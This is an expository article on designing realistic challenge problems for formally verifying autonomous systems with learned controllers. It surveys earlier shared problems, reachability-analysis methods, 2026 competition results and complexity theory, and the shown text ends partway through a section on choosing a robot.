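# Designing a realistic challenge problem for verifying autonomous systems that use machine learning

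## Why verification researchers share challenge problems

Verification means finding out whether a system meets its stated requirements. Researchers working on autonomous systems, machines that decide for themselves how to reach a goal, often practise verification on challenge problems. A challenge problem is a fully described example system, published with its requirements, that many groups attempt so that they can compare their methods. A very small one might involve a wheeled robot that drives down a corridor and measures its distance to the walls ten times a second. A neural network turns the measurements into steering commands, and the requirement is that the robot never hits a wall.

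The obvious way to check is to test the robot by driving or simulating it from many starting positions. A single crash shows that the robot can fail, but a thousand runs without one do not prove that it is safe, because there are infinitely many starting positions and the bad one may lie between two that worked. Formal verification replaces the runs with a mathematical proof that covers all permitted starting positions. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) explains that, for many complex systems, such a proof has to be about a model of the system rather than the system itself. If the real floor is more slippery than the model allows, the proof no longer applies. A runtime monitor covers part of this gap. It is a program that checks the robot as it runs and reports when a requirement or an assumption fails. It can do little more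 than report. In one of the paper's examples, a monitor detects that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but cannot by itself choose between braking earlier in future and stopping altogether.

The neural network is the robot's learned component, so its behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. The plant is what the network steers, which here means the chassis, wheels and motors, described by equations of motion. The network and plant form a closed loop, in which each command moves the robot, the movement changes the measurements, and the new measurements determine the next command. A proof about the network alone, the open-loop case, may not show that the robot is safe in the closed loop. For example, even if the network is proven to always steer right when the left wall is near and left when the right wall is near, the robot may still swing wider and wider until it hits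 one of them.

### What sharing buys and what it costs

A usable challenge problem contains a model of the plant and its sensors, the trained network, the set of states in which the system may start, at least one requirement, and rules about what counts as an answer. Most researchers call this package a benchmark or a case study. One system, one set of starting states and one requirement make up an instance, which is a single question for a tool to answer. Abate, Althoff and colleagues list three possible answers in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*: the requirement holds, it fails (often with an example run to show how), or the result is "unknown", typically because the tool ran out of time.

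Without shared problems, each research group picks its own. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, tabulated many studies and the example each one used. They include surgical robots, robot footballers, foraging swarms and a household robot setting a table, and few of the studies share an example. Readers can't tell from such a table whether the method that worked on the footballers would have worked on the surgical robot, or how many examples the researchers tried before settling on one that suited their tool.

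Many of these machines are hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches of mode. Abate and colleagues point out that for hybrid systems even the basic question of which states are reachable is undecidable in many cases (no algorithm can always answer it), and that no sharp bounds exist on how long a computation will take. Since theory does not settle what a method can do, researchers have to find out through trials, and repeated trials show where the current limits are. In the competition that Abate and colleagues help to organise, the group for linear systems dropped a 48-variable model of a building and added models with up to a million variables.

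A shared problem also gives roboticists and logicians something to work on together. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop that joined two such communities. They observe that formal-methods researchers often lack detailed examples of industrial scale, while agents and robotics researchers tend not to know what formal methods can now do.

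The drawback of shared problems is that researchers concentrate on whatever those problems contain, and their tools become good at those problems in particular. In the competition, participants help to choose the instances and may adjust their tool's settings for each one. Abate and colleagues defend this because it shows every tool in its most suitable configuration, but they concede that using many of these tools properly still requires expert knowledge. The results therefore show what a tool's developers can achieve on a problem they have already seen, and an engineer with a new robot should expect worse results. Industrial examples ought to correct for this, but they are hard to obtain, lean towards certain classes of problem, and tend to be either far too hard or too easy to separate the tools.

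Despite these drawbacks, shared problems bring useful scrutiny. Abate and colleagues have found no cheating since the competition began in 2017, but they have found several successes that were really lucky results of a mistake in the model or the requirement. A group working alone on its own example would have been less likely to notice. The drawbacks look like good reasons to renew the problems and vary the questions, but they are weak reasons to return to private examples.

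### From a steam boiler to hybrid systems

Verification researchers were sharing challenge problems before they took an interest in neural networks. In June 1995 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany for a "competition" in which each represented one method and had to apply it to the control of the same steam boiler. According to Kiel University's page for the event, the organisers thought thorough comparison was crucial to both industrial uptake and scientific progress. Abrial, Börger and Langmaack derived the boiler problem from a text that an outside author had written for a risk research institute in Ontario. The resulting book, *Formal Methods for Industrial Applications* (1996), contains 21 papers chosen from 33 candidate solutions.

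Mondex, an electronic purse on a smart card, became a shared problem in 2006. Its developers had proved its security by hand in the 1990s, in about 200 pages of proof and another 100 deriving the rules they used. An email from that time called checking so large a proof by machine, at reasonable cost, "beyond the state of the art". Ten years later eight groups did it with different tools, according to GC6's *Mondex*, the record kept by a research programme on dependable systems. They found errors in the original, including a wrong case analysis and an undocumented assumption. Some groups, the "Archaeologists", changed the documents as little as possible to be sure that their results applied to the original purse. Others, the "Technologists", translated or rebuilt the model to suit the best tools available. One rebuilt version took about two weeks of effort and one nearly untouched version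 about eight, but the two teams were proving things about different models, so these figures can't be used to rank the tools. A designer who lets entrants rebuild the system therefore can't fully compare their results.

The pacemaker challenge was even looser. The medical device maker Boston Scientific released the specification of an older pacemaker, and SQRL, a software laboratory at McMaster University, managed the contest. In its *Pacemaker Formal Methods Challenge*, the laboratory offered to accept anything from a formal requirements document to complete software on specified hardware. Wassyng warned would-be hosts in *The Educational Value of Grand Challenge Problems* that the "challenge does not run itself", and reported that the problem proved unexpectedly good for teaching.

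Other organisers tied their problems to a regular meeting. ABZ, a conference on methods that describe a system through its states, set problems on aircraft landing gear in 2014, a hemodialysis machine in 2016 and railway signalling in 2018, as ABZ 2018 lists them, and on an automated highway driver in 2025. ABZ 2021's *Case Study* also encouraged new solutions to old problems, with a section comparing them to earlier ones, which is an easy way to keep a problem in use. A regular slot does not guarantee many papers, though. Only two of the 20 papers in the 2026 proceedings, *Rigorous State-Based Methods*, are case-study papers.

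ARCH, the workshop on applied verification for continuous and hybrid systems, is the most important series for robots and vehicles. It has run the competition described above since 2017 and added a yearly category for neural controllers in 2019. ARCH's *Call for Submissions* for the first meeting, in 2014, listed four criteria for a new problem: relevance, clarity, tractability, and whether verification could show something that simulation could not easily show. Tractability meant that the problem lay roughly within the scope of known approaches. The current call, ARCH's *14th Int. Workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, for a meeting in June 2027, no longer lists tractability, and the organisers welcome problems "not necessarily yet solvable".

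### A straight road that no tool could describe

A proposal about self-driving cars showed how far out of reach a challenge problem can be. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) started from a driving policy called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua had proposed the year before. The policy was motivated by a calculation that a company would need about a billion hours of data to show by driving alone that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours. Collecting that data would take a thousand employees driving day and night for 114 years, and they would have to start again after every change to the system. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors instead wrote rules of conduct and argued by hand that a car that follows them is never to blame for a crash. Roohi and colleagues wanted an automatic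 tool to prove this.

Their model has a finite number of cars on a straight road, none of them reversing. At its centre is the smallest safe distance *d* between a rear car and the car in front:

*d* = *ρv*₁ + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *ρa*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration, *b* is the minimum braking it must achieve, and *B* is the front car's maximum braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, pessimistically assuming that it is still accelerating. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the result is below a fixed minimum, that minimum applies instead. With both cars at 30 metres per second, a response time of one second, and 2, 4 and 8 metres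 per second squared for *a*, *b* and *B*, the formula gives about 103 metres. A similar formula covers sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous when both distances are too small. If the lengthwise distance was the last to become unsafe, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder once its response time has passed.

Roohi and colleagues then set five problems, each a claim to prove or disprove. The first is that cars following the policy never collide, and the second is that this holds despite small errors in their positions. The third is that cars can follow the policy at all, and the fourth is that they can still do so while deviating slightly. The fifth is that every accident has at least one responsible party. The third and fourth are included because a policy that forbids every action would prevent collisions, but no car could follow it.

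Writing the rules down exactly exposed problems before anyone used a verification tool. The hand proof had assumed that each car knows the others' positions and speeds without delay. Roohi and colleagues let the observations be up to *ρ* seconds old, and argued informally that the cars can then crash. They also noticed that the original policy never let a rear car move forward again once it had stopped in a dangerous situation. Their own version treats cars as points and defines an accident as two cars sharing a position, so an arbitrarily small shift of one car turns any collision into a near miss. No policy can therefore be "robustly unsafe" as they define it, and that part of the second problem has a trivial answer.

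They could not solve the problems automatically, because none of the nine tools they examined could express them. Some tools could not handle nonlinear dynamics, or accelerations known only as a range. Others needed limits on time or on the values of the variables. None supported delays or could express robustness to small errors. Setting the response time to zero would not have helped, because the policy depends on when the danger began, and therefore on past states.

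The proposal is valuable as a wish list for tool builders, but it is a poor way to compare tools because it stops every one of them at the first step. The only simplification offered was to fix the number of cars and the parameter values. The problem also has no learned component. Its cars follow written rules, which is the part of a modern vehicle that mathematicians were already best equipped to handle.

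### The first problems with neural controllers

The boiler, the purse and the landing gear share that limitation. Each comes with a readable specification written by people, and a proof can follow its structure case by case. A trained network is a large collection of numbers that nobody chose one by one. It has no such cases, so a proof has to work through the arithmetic.

By 2019 there were tools for doing that arithmetic and others for plants with nonlinear equations of motion. In *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) warned that simply combining the two leads to severe overestimation. The corridor robot shows how this can happen. To cover all runs at once, a tool computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the robot can reach. The network tool uses that set to compute a range of possible steering commands.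 The plant tool does not receive information about which command belongs to which position, so it has to allow for every pairing, including a robot beside the left wall that steers left. The set grows at each step until it touches a wall that the robot would never reach.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues responded with a collection of closed-loop problems for others to try. The plants have two to six variables, and the networks have from 11 to a few hundred neurons. Several are standard exercises from control and reinforcement learning, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The problem closest to a real vehicle is an adaptive cruise control. Its network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, and the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, and outputs an acceleration. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart at 30 to 32 metres per second, and the lead car suddenly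 slows down. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds, which is about 52 metres at the start. A tool proved this in about 305 seconds for a network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The proof covers the closed loop, as intended, but the network receives exact values, with no radar or camera involved.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, took the opposite approach and turned a well-known open-loop example into a closed-loop one. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had compressed two gigabytes of its lookup tables into 45 small neural networks totaling about five megabytes, and these became one of the most widely used examples for checking a network in isolation. Sheikhi and Bak objected that such checks cannot guarantee that the system works, because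 safety depends on where a series of turn commands takes the aircraft. They connected the networks to a model of two aircraft, with one decision per second, and defined eight tests. The easiest varies only the intruder's starting position. In the last, the starting distance, the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds all vary, and Sheikhi and Bak judged that the tools of the time could not fully verify it.

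Unlike the straight road, these steps give a tool somewhere to start. Some of the answers are also known. Sheikhi and Bak ran a million random simulations per test and found collisions in all eight tests where both aircraft flew at the same altitude. A tool that claimed to prove any of these tests safe across its whole range of starting states would be wrong, so the open question is which of those states are safe.

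Learned components are still the exception in the examples that researchers share. Farrell and colleagues describe 11 case studies in their 2026 report and mark machine learning as "not central" in eight of them. They recommend treating case study design as a research challenge in its own right, and want examples "realistic enough to matter, yet structured enough to support rigorous comparison".

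## Judging what current tools can prove about a learned controller

To set a problem of useful difficulty, a designer has to know what existing tools can prove. Most tools for closed-loop systems use reachability analysis. They compute the reachable set, which is all the states the system can be in at a given time, and compare it with the states the requirement forbids.

A tool starts with the set of permitted initial states and bounds the commands the network could give from any of them. It then uses the plant's equations of motion to find which states the system could be in when the next command is due. If none of those states is unsafe, the tool repeats these steps from the new set until it has covered the time stated in the requirement. When the plant moves continuously, the tool must also bound the motion between commands, because a robot can hit a wall and move clear of it before the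 network next runs.

Tools can rarely compute reachable sets exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set, and the tool has a proof. A tool is called sound if it never declares a false requirement proved. If the larger set does contain an unsafe state, the reachable set may not, so failing to certify a controller does not show that it is unsafe, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. They also describe how a finite calculation can give a proof for all time. If the set computed at one step lies entirely inside the set from the step before, the system can never leave that earlier set.

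Refuting a requirement means finding one run that breaks it, and the search for such a run is called falsification. An ordinary simulation is not quite enough to prove a violation, because it rounds numbers and moves through time in small steps. The developers of CORA, one of the tools below, therefore simulate random runs first, then use reachability analysis to repeat any run that breaks the requirement, starting from only that run's initial state.

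### How a small loss of precision grows

Suppose a robot's only state is *x*, its distance in metres from the centre line of a corridor. At each step, *x*(*k*+1) = *x*(*k*) + 0.5*u*(*k*), and the controller's command is *u* = −*x*. The robot starts between 1 and 2 metres from the line. Each step halves the distance, so the true set of possible distances is [0.5, 1] after one step, [0.25, 0.5] after two, and about a millimetre wide after ten.

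A tool might instead compute the ranges of *x* and *u* separately and combine them as if they were unrelated. At the start, *x* is in [1, 2] and *u* is in [−2, −1]. The smallest sum pairs the smallest *x* with the smallest *u*, giving 1 − 1 = 0, and the largest gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the tool gets [0, 1.5]. The robot cannot actually reach 0 in this step, because at 1 metre it gets the command −1, not −2. The next two sets are [−0.75, 1.5] and [−1.5, 1.875]. The width grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step and is about 58 metres after ten steps. With a wall at −1, the tool would return "unknown" at the third step, even though the robot never crosses the centre line.

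Keeping the link between *x* and *u* solves this problem. Substituting the controller into the plant equation gives *x* − 0.5*x* = 0.5*x*, which yields the exact answer. The substitution is this easy only because the controller and plant are both linear. Trained networks are nonlinear, and most plants contain sines or products of variables, so tool builders have developed several ways to keep as much of the link as is computationally practical.

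### Methods for keeping the link

Linear bound propagation encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its input, where the crude tool used two fixed numbers. Most of the lost precision comes from neurons that might or might not be active. A ReLU neuron, a very common kind, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph has a corner. When its input could be positive or negative, a line through the two ends of the graph bounds it from above, and a line through the corner with any slope from 0 to 1 bounds it from below. Suppose the controller is *u* = −ReLU(*x*) and *x* lies in [−1, 2]. Treating *x* and *u* as unrelated puts the next state in [−2, 2]. The linear bounds give [−1, 1], which is exact, if the lower line has slope 1, and [−1, 2] if it has slope 0. Tools can adjust such slopes automatically, and the calculation runs well on graphics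 processors.

Taylor models do a similar job for the plant. They describe each state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, *x* − *x*³/6 matches sin *x* to within 0.0003 for angles up to half a radian. The polynomial preserves the link to the starting values, but the interval loses it and tends to grow from step to step. A longer polynomial leaves a smaller interval but takes longer to compute with, so developers usually choose its length for each problem.

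With a zonotope, the tool describes a set by a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The robot's starting interval becomes 1.5 + 0.5*s*. The command is then −1.5 − 0.5*s* with the same *s*, so the next state is 0.75 + 0.25*s*, which is again exact. In two dimensions, a zonotope can tilt with the motion, whereas an upright box has to grow to cover a tilted set. Each time the tool approximates a bend in the network's function, it adds a direction to cover the error, and a long list of directions slows it down. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the multipliers, so they can represent curved sets.

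The simplest remedy is to split the starting set. The tool cuts the set into pieces, analyses each one separately and reports a proof only if every piece passes. In the corridor example, halving the starting interval halves the width at every later step. The crude tool would need 58 pieces to bring the width down to about a metre after ten steps, and more than 3,300 after twenty. The number of pieces also multiplies across dimensions, so splitting each of four state variables into 58 intervals would produce over 11 million pieces. The pieces are easy to analyse in parallel, but splitting can't make up for a method that loses a lot of precision at each step.

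A branch-and-bound tool computes bounds for the whole problem, discards the parts it has proved, splits the rest, and repeats until nothing is left or it finds a real violation. It can split the range of an input, or it can split on a neuron that could be either active or inactive, which gives two cases in which that neuron is linear. For a ReLU network on its own, this can eventually settle every question, but the number of cases may double with each undecided neuron. In a closed loop, the curvature of the plant's dynamics adds errors that splitting neurons does not remove.

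### The 2026 competition

The neural-controller category of ARCH's yearly competition shows what these methods can prove. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*) ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, all on the same server with a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the plant, along with branch and bound. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. immrax tracks intervals or many-sided shapes with linear bounds, and its developers let the network act continuously instead of at fixed time steps.

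The adaptive cruise control problem took about 305 seconds to prove in 2019. Its state is the position, speed and acceleration of two cars, and the network gives a command every 0.1 seconds for five seconds, so a tool has to analyze 50 control steps. All four tools now prove that the cars keep a safe distance in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. Faster hardware accounts for an unknown part of that speedup, but either way, a designer can no longer use this problem to distinguish between the tools.

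In the vertical collision avoidance benchmark, one aircraft descends towards another. Once a second, one of nine neural networks advises its pilot, chosen according to the previous advice. Each network has three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and scores nine possible instructions, such as "do not climb". The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other, descending at one of four speeds between 19.5 and 28.5 feet per second. It must not be within 100 feet of the other aircraft vertically at any of the next ten steps. At the fastest descent, it could lose almost all of its margin above that limit in the first second.

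The pilot may choose among several accelerations for most instructions, and the requirement must hold for every choice. The three tools applied to this benchmark checked only pilots who always choose the middle acceleration or always choose the one that brings the aircraft closest together. A violation in either case refutes the requirement, since the pilot is allowed to make those choices, but a proof in both cases does not establish it, since a pilot could mix the two. The requirement is therefore false for the three faster descents and, strictly speaking, unresolved for the slowest.

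The quadrotor has 12 state variables, covering position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and gives a command every 0.1 seconds. The altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, from any start with each position and velocity within 0.4 of zero. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, and JuliaReach could not prove it.

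Spacecraft docking looks easier on paper. It has only four state variables, the relative position and velocity of two craft in a plane, and its equations of motion are linear. The network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and acts once a second for 40 seconds. The requirement is a speed limit that tightens as the craft approach each other:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2*n* × distance, with *n* = 0.001027

No tool has proved that the controller obeys the speed limit for the full range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the requirement being nonlinear, the only such requirement in the set. The small margin at the start may also make the proof difficult. The limit is 0.403 metres per second at the nearest permitted starting point, about 99 metres away, and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396. An over-approximation that adds even 0.01 metres per second there would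 break the limit. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which fits this explanation.

The other eight benchmarks are a weight swinging on a cart (TORA), a simple car, single and double pendulums, an airplane, a rotating rigid body, a robot navigating past an obstacle, and a pole balanced on a cart. The 12 benchmarks give 23 instances. The table lists each tool's answer and its time in seconds, and a dash means there is no result.

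| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved 3.2 | proved 2.9 | proved 0.12 | proved 0.49 |
| TORA, stay in a box | proved 9.0 | proved 2.9 | – | proved 65.6 |
| TORA, reach goal, sigmoid network | proved 4.7 | proved 7.1 | proved 0.04 | proved 0.15 |
| TORA, reach goal, tanh network | proved 2.4 | proved 5.9 | proved 0.04 | proved 0.12 |
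| Simple car (unicycle model) | proved 8.0 | proved 10.5 | – | proved 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | proved 4.1 | proved 0.65 | refuted 0.03 | proved 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | unknown 5.6 | proved 67.3 | – | proved 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, more robust network | refuted 5.6 | refuted 1.2 | – | refuted 0.39 |
| Airplane | refuted 6.8 | refuted 6.1 | – | refuted 1.9 |
| Rigid-body attitude | proved 5.2 | proved 3.2 | refuted 0.92 | proved 7.2 |
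| Quadrotor | proved 33.4 | proved 3,465.8 | – | unknown 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown 95.0 | – | – | unknown 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard network | proved 411.6 | proved 134.9 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust network | proved 2.3 | proved 22.5 | proved 32.6 | proved 7.6 |
| Pole on a cart | proved 227.2 (smaller starting set) | unknown 6.5 | – | – |
| Vertical avoidance, middle, 19.5 ft/s | proved 0.22 | proved 0.28 | – | proved 0.02 |
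| Vertical avoidance, middle, 22.5 ft/s | proved 0.13 | proved 0.39 | – | proved <0.01 |
| Vertical avoidance, middle, 25.5 ft/s | refuted 0.07 | refuted 0.03 | – | refuted <0.01 |
| Vertical avoidance, middle, 28.5 ft/s | refuted 0.06 | refuted 0.03 | – | refuted <0.01 |
| Vertical avoidance, closest, 19.5 ft/s | proved 0.12 | proved 0.27 | – | – |
| Vertical avoidance, closest, 22.5 ft/s | refuted 0.06 | refuted 0.20 | – | – |
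| Vertical avoidance, closest, 25.5 ft/s | refuted 0.04 | refuted 0.03 | – | – |
| Vertical avoidance, closest, 28.5 ft/s | refuted 0.03 | refuted 0.04 | – | – |

If the pilot's fixed habits are taken as given, the tools between them settled 21 of the 23 instances, proving 14 and refuting seven. Only docking and the pole on a cart remain open as stated. The pole is hard partly because its network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps.

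The two disagreements in the immrax column have different causes. On the single pendulum, immrax's developers changed the timing of the network, and the changed system does fail. On the rigid body, Sasaki and colleagues mark the result as refuted in their table but write in the text that immrax verified the requirement, so one of the two must be a mistake. They also describe the benchmark's aim as showing that the requirement does not hold, although three tools proved that it does. This sort of confusion is likely when designers write their requirements only in prose.

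Three tools refuted the airplane's safety property within seven seconds. The airplane has 12 state variables, but a refutation needs only one unsafe run, so this result is weak evidence that the tools can prove safety for plants of that size. The airplane's three angles may start anywhere from 0 to 1 and must never exceed 1, so some permitted starting states are already on the edge of the safe region. The only proof about a plant with 12 variables is for the quadrotor, and six of the quadrotor's variables start at exactly zero.

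Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the networks are small. None has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the airplane has the most plant-side inputs and outputs, with 12 and 6. Each controller receives its state variables as exact numbers, whereas a low-resolution camera image would supply thousands of inputs. Researchers can already analyse larger networks in isolation, and a separate competition covers those.

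The tools made little progress after 2025. On the same benchmarks and server, the pattern of proved, refuted and unknown instances hardly changed. The clearest improvement was in JuliaReach's speed after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, with its time on the less robust double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. Since the cruise control and several other benchmarks now take seconds, the set has split into problems that are too easy to be informative and a couple that nobody can solve. Sasaki and colleagues ask for larger networks, richer plants and harder requirements.

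### Branch and bound across the whole loop

One way to prove more is to analyze the network and the plant together. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built a tool called CLIPPER that chains all the time steps of the closed loop into a single calculation, like one deep network. It encloses each curved term in the plant's equations between two flat surfaces, so that linear bound propagation can run through the plant as well as the network.

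By default, CLIPPER encloses the states in a new box at each step, which loses the links between one step and the next. If a box fails the check, the tool goes back and carries linear bounds from the start through to that step, which recovers many of those links. It can also split the set of states in the middle of a run, whereas most tools can split only the starting set. On two benchmarks, splitting in the middle made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set into the same number of pieces, and took roughly 15 to 25 per cent more time.

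Akinwande and colleagues tested the tool on nine of the 12 competition systems, which gave 12 instances. They used versions in which the plant moves in jumps, one per command. The requirement holds in eight of these instances, and the table shows how many seconds each tool took to prove it. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify are older tools that translate the whole problem into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

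| Instance | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | immrax | CROWN-Reach | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111.0 | 10.0 | no proof | 60.4 |
| TORA, stay in a box | 0.7 | 562.0 | 984.0 | 6.1 | no proof | 2.0 |
| Simple car (unicycle model) | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 | no proof | no proof | 13.3 |
| Rigid-body attitude | 3.5 | unsupported | unsupported | 20.0 | 2.4 | no proof |
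| Quadrotor | no proof | unsupported | unsupported | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | unsupported | unsupported | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Navigation, standard network | 865.1 | unsupported | unsupported | no proof | no proof | 265.1 |
| Navigation, robust network | 105.5 | unsupported | unsupported | no proof | no proof | 7.4 |

CLIPPER was faster than the two older tools wherever they gave an answer, sometimes by a factor of about a thousand, and it accepts kinds of network that they can't handle. Its advantage over CORA is smaller. Akinwande and colleagues credit CLIPPER with solving ten instances and CORA with eight, but this includes cases where the requirement is false and the tool only had to compute the sets. CLIPPER proved the requirement in six instances and CORA in five. CORA was also faster on three of the instances that both proved.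 Its final sets were more often the smallest, probably because CLIPPER describes its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which fit badly when the vehicle turns.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages tools designed for continuous motion. CROWN-Reach had no mode for plants that move in discrete steps, so Akinwande and colleagues had to alter its source code. The altered version proved one of the eight instances, while the usual version proved 14 of the competition's 23.

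The change to jumps also altered some of the results. In the competition, every tool proved that TORA reaches its goal with the sigmoid and tanh networks, and three tools proved the single pendulum's requirement. All three requirements fail in the versions with jumps. Two tools had proved the quadrotor's requirement in the competition, but none could settle it in the version with jumps. A designer who lets entrants choose whether time is continuous will therefore collect answers to different problems.

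CLIPPER can split on neurons or on states and chooses whichever split is expected to bring the larger improvement, but on these benchmarks it never chose a neuron. Most of the error came from the plant, because the networks are small and mostly behave linearly over the sets in question. The simple car's network has 500 neurons, and only seven were ever undecided in the first pass. A good score on these problems is therefore mainly evidence that a tool can handle equations of motion, and only weak evidence that it can handle learned components.

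Akinwande and colleagues also tried a problem where the network is the harder part. A car must brake for a stopped obstacle, and a convolutional network sets how hard it brakes based on a camera image, which a second network generates from the car's distance to the obstacle. Earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER's developers settled 1,116 of those. A simple argument about braking distances, which does not examine the network, settles 1,105 of the 1,116, so analysing the network added only 11. The image experiments took 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor. This result is a better guide than the competition table to how well current tools handle learned perception.

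Kresse and colleagues avoid having to bound a network by using a learned controller that divides the state space into finitely many cells and gives one fixed command in each. A tool can then read off the command exactly. When the analysis fails, their method changes the commands in selected cells, looking further back in time if the last moment is too late to avoid a crash. It repaired controllers for cruise control, docking and a two-dimensional car until they passed. These results suggest that the choice of controller can matter as much as the choice of tool, but they don't settle the competition's docking instance, whose controller is an ordinary network.

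### What the hardness results imply

Papers on this subject often describe verifying a neural network as NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding an input that makes a ReLU network misbehave is in NP because a proposed input can be checked by running the network on it. "Complete" means that a quick method for this problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Proving that no bad input exists is the complementary problem, which belongs to the class coNP.

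Therefore, no exact verification method can be fast on all networks unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow (2026) describes that question as still open in *Another Step Towards Optiland*. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Exact verification also remains hard in the worst case after random noise is added to the weights, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026).

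These theorems describe the worst case, so they don't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Seven undecided neurons, as in the simple car, give at most 128 combinations to check. The theorems also concern exact answers, and a tool that may return "unknown" can be quick every time. Finally, they cover only the network and not the system it controls, so nobody could have used them to predict that docking, with four variables and a linear plant, would remain unsolved for longer than the quadrotor.

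NP-completeness does not imply that the time must grow exponentially either. Theorists relied on a further assumption for that, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It said that every method for solving 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic followed with its own. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) gives the new running time. Its exponent is proportional to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows a little more slowly than *n*.

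Claims of unavoidable exponential time that rested on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, including some about neural networks. For example, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) argues that, if the hypothesis holds, no method for deciding whether a ReLU network's output can be positive is fundamentally faster than a known one. That method's running time is the input size raised to a power that depends on the number of layers multiplied by the number of inputs. Whether a much faster method exists is again an open question.

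None of this makes today's tools faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version will ever beat the search methods that practical 3-SAT solvers already use.

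## Choosing the robot, its mission and its learned parts

It is better to start from a machine that somebody needs, because a designer who starts from what the verification tools can handle is likely to end up with another pendulum or cart. Five questions then help to decide whether the machine would make a good challenge problem.

Almost every serious candidate passes the test of whether a failure would matter. At the workshop behind the 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues, one group rated the case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, and all of the case studies scored 4 or 5 for risk. They differed much more in how quickly a person would have to take over if the system asked for help. This difference is more useful to a designer, because a mistake by the learned component need not cause an accident if a person has plenty of time to step in.

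A closed-loop proof needs the robot's equations of motion, so the designer must be able to publish them. A manufacturer may refuse to release its own. The equations can have gaps if the designer bounds the unknowns. For example, if nobody knows the ocean current, the problem can allow any current up to a stated speed, and a proof has to cover all of them.

Groups outside the designer's laboratory can check that the equations describe the real robot only if they can buy the hardware. The BlueROV2, a small remote-controlled underwater vehicle, is a good choice by this measure. *From market-ready ROVs to low-cost AUVs* (2021) gives a starting price of £2,500, a weight under 12 kilograms and a depth rating of 100 metres. Researchers have to add the autonomy themselves, but *Onboard Vision and MPC Navigation for Underwater Robots* (2026) comes with design files, a parts list and software instructions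 for a housing that holds a computer and a stereo camera. The housing fits an existing vehicle without changes to the vehicle's parts.

A proof about a mission with more than one phase has to connect the phases. When a robot switches from searching for a pipe to following it, for example, the second phase starts wherever the first one ended. In a single-phase mission, the designer can choose a simple set of starting states.

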